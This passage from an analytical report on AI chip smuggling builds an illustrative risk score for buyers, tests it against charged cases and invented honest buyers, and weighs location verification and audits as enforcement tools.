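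*AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) lists shell companies, fake compliance audits and Southeast Asian intermediaries as common methods, based on the two American cases charged in March 2026. Southeast Asia appears in ten of the eleven rows, although legitimate trade also passes through the region. Prosecutors have described a staged audit only at Company-1. Only large buyers may need to stage one, because smaller buyers are rarely audited.

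Fortune (2026) describes corporate compliance programmes as the intended "cure-all" for chip smuggling. The cases suggest that the programmes' success depends on someone independent testing the buyer's claims. That happened with the Thai order and may soon happen at Megaspeed. *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. If the auditors are independent and use tests that would have exposed Company-1's dummy servers, the audit could settle whether the missing-goods signal in Megaspeed's row reflects diversion or only slow installation.

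## Whether a combined risk score would have ranked these cases highly

If sellers, banks, carriers and government agencies had pooled their records, a simple risk score would probably have put Hao Global near the top of an investigator's queue. Most of the other cases would have scored lower than some honest buyers. The score was created for this report as an illustration, and no agency or company is known to use it.

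### One point per signal

A buyer gets one point for each of the ten signals. The lower end of each range in the table counts only signals that an outsider is known to have had on record by that date. The upper end also counts every signal that may have been on record by then, including the unknown ones. A signal that apparently came to light only in a later search gets no points.

The first score applies just before the first charged shipment, and the second just before the last. The first score can be at most eight, because a surge in orders and missing goods normally require an earlier order. English's servers never shipped, so his scores apply to the hold on his first order and to his second order in April 2024.

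The columns for a single holder give known points only, since nobody has published a full account of what any one company could see.

| Case | First shipment, seller alone | First shipment, all records | Last shipment, best single holder | Last shipment, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX | 1 | 1–6 | 1 (several) | 4–7 |
| Earthmade | 0 | 0–5 | 1 (Malaysian official) | 1–7 |
| Janford | 1 | 1–7 | 2 (bank) | 2–9 |
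| Hao Global | 3 | 3–7 | 4 (seller) | 6–9 |
| Relabelled exports, Houston | 0 | 0–6 | 1 (customs or forwarder) | 2–8 |
| English's Thai orders | 1 | 1–7 | 1 (seller or chip maker) | 1–8 |
| Aperia | 0 | 0–6 | 0 | 0–8 |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 0 | 0–7 | 0 | 0–9 |
| Flying Tiger | 1 | 1–7 | 1 (seller) | 1–9 |
| Company-1 | 0 | 0–7 | 2 (seller) | 3–9 |
| Megaspeed | 1 | 1–7 | 3 (Nvidia) | 3–9 |

Pooling the records adds no known points at the first shipment, because sellers could already see all eight early signals. By the last shipment, pooling raises the total from 16 to 23. ALX's score rises the most, from one point to four.

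The ranges are very wide. Luxuriate Your Life could score anywhere from zero to nine points, so its low score may only reflect how little the Singapore authorities have published.

### Three honest buyers

A combined risk score is useful only if honest buyers score lower than smugglers. The three buyers below are invented, but each of their warning signs is common in legitimate trade.

The first is a Malaysian data-centre company founded in 2024. A lender in Singapore finances its servers and pays the manufacturer directly. A freight forwarder takes delivery because the building is unfinished, and the order is far larger than the company's revenue. Together, these facts give it four points (signals 1, 4, 7 and 9). Its score rises to six when it rushes a second order before a rule change while the first servers are still in boxes because the power connection is late.

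The second is an established cloud firm that has bought GPUs since before 2022. It gets one point because another company in its group pays the bills, and a second point when it triples its orders.

The third is a reseller in Singapore that supplies a university. It has sold computers for many years but is new to AI servers, takes delivery at its own warehouse, and places an order larger than its annual revenue. It scores three points on both dates.

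| Honest buyer | First shipment | Last shipment | Cases it outranks on known points before the last shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data-centre company | 4 | 6 | All except Hao Global, with which it ties |
| Established cloud firm | 1 | 2 | Earthmade, English, Aperia, Luxuriate Your Life, Flying Tiger |
| University's reseller | 3 | 3 | The same five, plus Janford and the relabelled exports |

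At the first shipment, the data-centre company would outrank all eleven cases.

This comparison makes the score look somewhat worse than it should, because the honest buyers' records are complete and those of the real cases have gaps. But even if every likely or possible signal counts as present, only ALX and Hao Global, with seven points each, would rank above the data-centre company. At the top of their ranges, all the cases would rank above it. The public evidence isn't enough to determine the exact ranking, but it shows that an honest new company can easily score as many points as a smuggler.

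### Weighting the signals

A plain count of signals gives a new customer the same weight as a false label. A better score would weight each signal by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal occurs in diverted shipments divided by how often it occurs in legitimate ones. If 60% of diverted shipments and 15% of legitimate ones had a signal, its ratio would be 4.

To use the ratios, an analyst starts with the odds of diversion before seeing any signals and multiplies them by the ratio for each signal. Suppose 1 shipment in 100 is diverted, so the odds are 1 to 99, and an order has three signals with ratios of 5, 4 and 10. The odds become 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%.

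This calculation assumes that each signal adds new information, but a third-party payer and a payment from Hong Kong may both come from the same bank transfer. If the signal with a ratio of 4 only repeats another, the analyst should leave it out, which lowers the probability to about 34%.

Nobody has published measured likelihood ratios for AI chip diversion, so the ones below are guesses based on how common each signal is in honest trade. Each point doubles the odds of diversion.

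| Assumed ratio | Points | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | New customer (1), delivery to a forwarder (4), surge or rush (6), third-party payer (7) |
| 4 | 2 | Money from China or Hong Kong (8), sums beyond known means (9), missing or uninstalled goods (10) |
| 8 | 3 | Business that doesn't fit the order (2) |
| 16 | 4 | End user who fails verification (3), misleading description or packaging (5) |

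When signals 7 and 8 come from the same payments, as they do for ALX, only signal 8 counts.

The score should also be able to go down. The next table adds a check in which someone independent of the buyer and the sales staff contacts the supposed end user and its data centre, and switches on a sample of any servers already delivered. A failed check adds four points for signal 3, and a pass takes away three. Those values assume that about 88% of diverting buyers and 5.5% of honest ones would fail. If the delivered servers are real, the two points for signal 10 are also removed.

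| Buyer | Weighted points before the last shipment | After an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 13 | 17 |
| New data-centre company (honest) | 8 | 3 |
| Company-1 | 7 | 11 |
| Janford | 5 | 9 |
| Relabelled exports, Houston | 5 | 9 |
| ALX | 4 | 8 |
| English's Thai orders | 4 | 4 (had already failed) |
| Megaspeed | 4 | −1 if it passed, 8 if it failed |
| University's reseller (honest) | 4 | 1 |
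| Flying Tiger | 3 | 7 |
| Earthmade | 2 | 6 |
| Established cloud firm (honest) | 2 | −1 |
| Aperia | 0 | 4 |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 0 | 4 |

Weighting alone doesn't solve the problem, because the honest data-centre company still ranks second. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, its eight points would mean a 72% chance of diversion. That is far too high, because four of its signals have a single cause. A new company often has little revenue, needs a lender and has to wait for its building. Counting those four signals as one, worth two points, reduces its total to four and the probability to 14%.

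The independent check separates the cases from the honest buyers much better. Every case except Megaspeed ends with at least four points, and every honest buyer ends with three or fewer. But this result is partly circular, because most of the charges involve a false end user, which is what the check detects.

The official guidance does not combine red flags into a score. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a company that sees one of the government's red flags should investigate and resolve it before going ahead. This approach suits English's first order, where a single failed verification was enough reason to stop. It is harder to apply to common flags, such as a new customer.

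### How many alerts would be false

Suppose investigators score 10,000 shipments, of which 100 are diverted, and the score flags 80% of the diverted shipments and 5% of the others. These assumed rates would produce 80 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of the alerts would be correct.

Even so, an investigator who worked through the alerts would find diversion about 14 times as often as one who picked shipments at random. The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common diversion is. With the same score, fewer than 2% of alerts would be real if 10 in 10,000 shipments were diverted, and about a third would be real if 300 were.

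Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best available estimate of the scale of smuggling. Its central estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had sent China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, or roughly 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. A few very large schemes could account for most of that computing power, so the share of shipments that were smuggled could be much lower than 3%. Among exports to small resellers in Southeast Asia, that share could be much higher.

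Investigators may not have time to check all 575 alerts, so the order matters too. If 1% of the honest shipments resembled the new data-centre company's, 99 would rank above ALX on the plain count, and an office that could examine only 50 shipments might never reach ALX.

False alerts would do the most harm if sellers refused every flagged order, because new companies in Malaysia would struggle to buy servers.

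Scores in other fields have similar limits. A model in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used data on people's movements to rank about 16,000 American businesses by how closely they resembled illicit massage parlours. The top 10% contained 52.8% of the known illicit ones in the test, but only about 90 of the 1,600 businesses in that group were known to be illicit. The true number was probably higher, since some illicit businesses may not have been identified. The model also worked best when it ranked each business by its most suspicious week instead of its average. A score for chip buyers might likewise work better if it used each buyer's most suspicious shipment instead of an average of all their shipments.

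### Published attempts to score chip diversion

No tested score for individual buyers of AI chips appears to have been published, though several proposals come close. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a report recommending that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) use machine learning to score shipments automatically, based on past evasion and adjusted for each port. The algorithms would also analyse the behaviour of freight forwarders. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes combining data analysis with certified distributors and approved carriers, which would tell BIS about any consignment that failed to arrive on time.

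*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that sellers file a standard report on each large buyer, covering its owners, sites, intended use and any red flags, and ending with a rating of low, medium or high risk. BIS staff would review every high-risk report. The paper leaves open how many chips a customer would have to buy before the seller must file a report.

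Other researchers have looked for diversion in trade data. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is useful evidence about the route, but it doesn't identify any buyer. *Pattern Recognition of Artificial Intelligence Hardware in Global Trade Data* also searches for anomalies in trade flows, but doesn't rank companies.

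The idea of a combined risk score predates the chip controls. C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021) applied machine learning to illicit nuclear trade and concluded that simple models save a lot of time and complex ones help with discovery. An article in the customs journal *WCO News* argued for software that finds outliers among shipments of sensitive goods, because checking names and product codes against lists is not enough.

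A customs model learns from shipments that officers have already inspected, which are usually a tiny fraction of the total. *GraphFC* (2023) addresses this problem in a study of importers who understate the value of their goods. Chip smuggling offers far fewer examples. Eleven sets of transactions, most of them unproven, are not nearly enough to train a reliable model.

The government may have internal methods for identifying high-risk shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered high risk. How they chose those shipments is not public. BIS's systems are an obstacle to more ambitious methods. The Office of Senator Jim Banks's *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (May 2026)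 described the agency's core technology, software and databases as antiquated.

### What a location check would have added

*5G CATS* (2026) notes that in the Los Angeles cases "the chips themselves reported nothing". A location check could have provided evidence that didn't depend on the buyer's papers.

The leading method of verifying a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is probably within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in southern Malaysia can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control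 battleground*, Erich Grunewald explained that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network fault can also cause a delay.

Researchers have built a basic version of location verification for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the network of trusted servers another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that smugglers could use unusually fast connections to make a chip seem closer, or take control of one of the servers. Someone with physical access might also extract a chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware. Their method correctly identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

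Some of this technology is now in commercial use. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which was optional for customers at first. A year later, it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of its products for BIS audits, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This requirement would presumably apply to buyers like Aperia and Megaspeed, but it would not apply to ALX, Janford and Hao Global, because they were American companies and didn't claim to rent out GPUs.

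No American law requires location checks yet. The Chip Security Act would require them, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In November it was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). An industry association had called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it.

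The table considers what a mandatory check might have shown if it had existed at the time.

| Case | What a check might have shown | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ALX | H100s from early shipments silent or too far away | Users in China could keep them offline |
| Earthmade | 27 servers not answering from Malaysia by March 2024 | They might still have been awaiting installation |
| Janford | Probably little about the 400 A100s | The known prototype was for the newer H100 |
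| Hao Global | First H100s not answering from the United States | Only about two months passed before the next big order |
| Relabelled exports, Houston | The chips' true identity, whatever the label | Nothing until someone switched them on |
| English's Thai orders | Nothing | No servers shipped |
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life | Servers that had left the region, if any did | A correct location doesn't prove who is using a server |
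| Flying Tiger | B300s missing from Taiwan | The Chinese coast is close, so the trusted server must be nearby |
| Company-1 | No reply from dummy machines or diverted servers | Boxed servers are silent too |
| Megaspeed | Which of its GPUs were unaccounted for | Late construction could explain the silence |

In most of these cases, the main evidence would have been that the chips did not respond. Chips can't respond while they are in transit or in a warehouse, and a smuggler can keep them off the internet. A missing response is informative only if the rules set a deadline, for example by pausing new sales until most of the servers sold earlier have responded.

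Such a rule would have helped most in the Company-1 case, because the dummy machines had no chips that could sign a reply. If the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 had been required to reply before it could order more, the alleged diversion of $510 million in servers in spring 2025 would have been much harder. Liaw or Chang might still have arranged an exception, unless Nvidia or BIS received the results directly.

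A check at Megaspeed could have produced a list of serial numbers, so that nobody had to argue over totals. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, while at least 136,000 had been imported. Inspectors could then have looked for the other roughly 50,000 in Megaspeed's warehouses.

Location checks would also reduce the number of false alerts. If we assume that 70% of the diverted shipments among the 575 alerts failed to report on time, along with 10% of the honest ones, investigators would be left with about 106 shipments, of which 56 (53%) were diverted. They would also have dropped 24 diverted shipments whose chips seemed to be in the right place.

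Inspectors would still have to visit the sites that failed. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that delay-based checks backed by physical inspections are the most practical combination. It says that they would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would be enough for a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if inspectors went more often to sites with more chips. That would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. The estimate depends on inspectors being able to recognise a dummy server.

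### Hindsight and missing cases

Choosing signals after reading the charges makes any score look better than it would have at the time. It would be fairer to set the rules using earlier cases and test them on later ones. An analyst in December 2025 might have chosen a cut-off of four known points, which would have flagged ALX and Hao Global but not the cloud firm or the university's reseller. None of the five cases first charged in 2026 reaches four points. Company-1 and Megaspeed, by far the largest of them, have three each.

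The cases also leave out smugglers who have never attracted attention. Epoch AI collected allegations covering the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, less than half its central estimate of what reached China. It assumes authorities and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a middle value of 25%. Successful smugglers may well use older companies, more believable end users and less conspicuous payments. If so, a score based on Janford and Hao Global would help find similar companies, but it would give the better smugglers low scores and lead to less scrutiny of them.

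The missing cases could also make the real signals look weaker than they are. If an analyst counted many buyers with Hong Kong payers as honest when they were diverting chips, the analyst would give that signal too little weight.

### False papers from insiders

The weighted score fails badly if it accepts evidence from people inside the alleged scheme. Super Micro's records on Company-1 showed the surge in orders, which adds one point. A reviewer who accepted the allegedly false leases as proof of the end user would have subtracted three points. The staged August 2025 audit would have removed any concern about missing goods. Company-1 would then have scored −2 and looked safer than the established cloud firm.

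The same problem affects Flying Tiger, the other case in which insiders allegedly helped. A score should therefore give no credit for documents, visits or approvals arranged by the buyer or by anyone who benefits from the sale. It should also record who lifted a compliance hold and why. At Company-1, repeated requests from sales staff to release held orders might have been a better warning than anything in the customer's file.

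### Two simpler rules

A bank might prefer to check only whether the payer matches the buyer or consignee. This rule would definitely catch only ALX, though it might catch five others. Company-1 apparently paid its own bills, so it would have passed. The rule would also flag two of the three honest buyers. To catch ALX, the bank would have needed the export papers as well as its own records, so the rule is not much easier to apply than a broader score.

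Ranking orders by value works better for finding the largest losses. *When Does Machine Learning Beat Value Sorting?* (Li, 2026) compared this approach with machine learning on delayed shipments, a different problem with the same shortage of inspectors. The machine-learning method combined the predicted severity of a delay with the shipment's value. When managers could review only 10% of shipments, it beat choosing the most valuable ones by 10.1 percentage points in one dataset but did about 5 points worse in the other two.

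In Epoch AI's list of allegations, Company-1 and Megaspeed account for about 89% of the computing power. Inspecting the largest buyers first would have reached both, whatever their risk scores. Many other large buyers are honest, but there are few enough of them that Nvidia could independently check each one's data centres before every major delivery. Janford would have been near the bottom of a list of buyers ranked by size.
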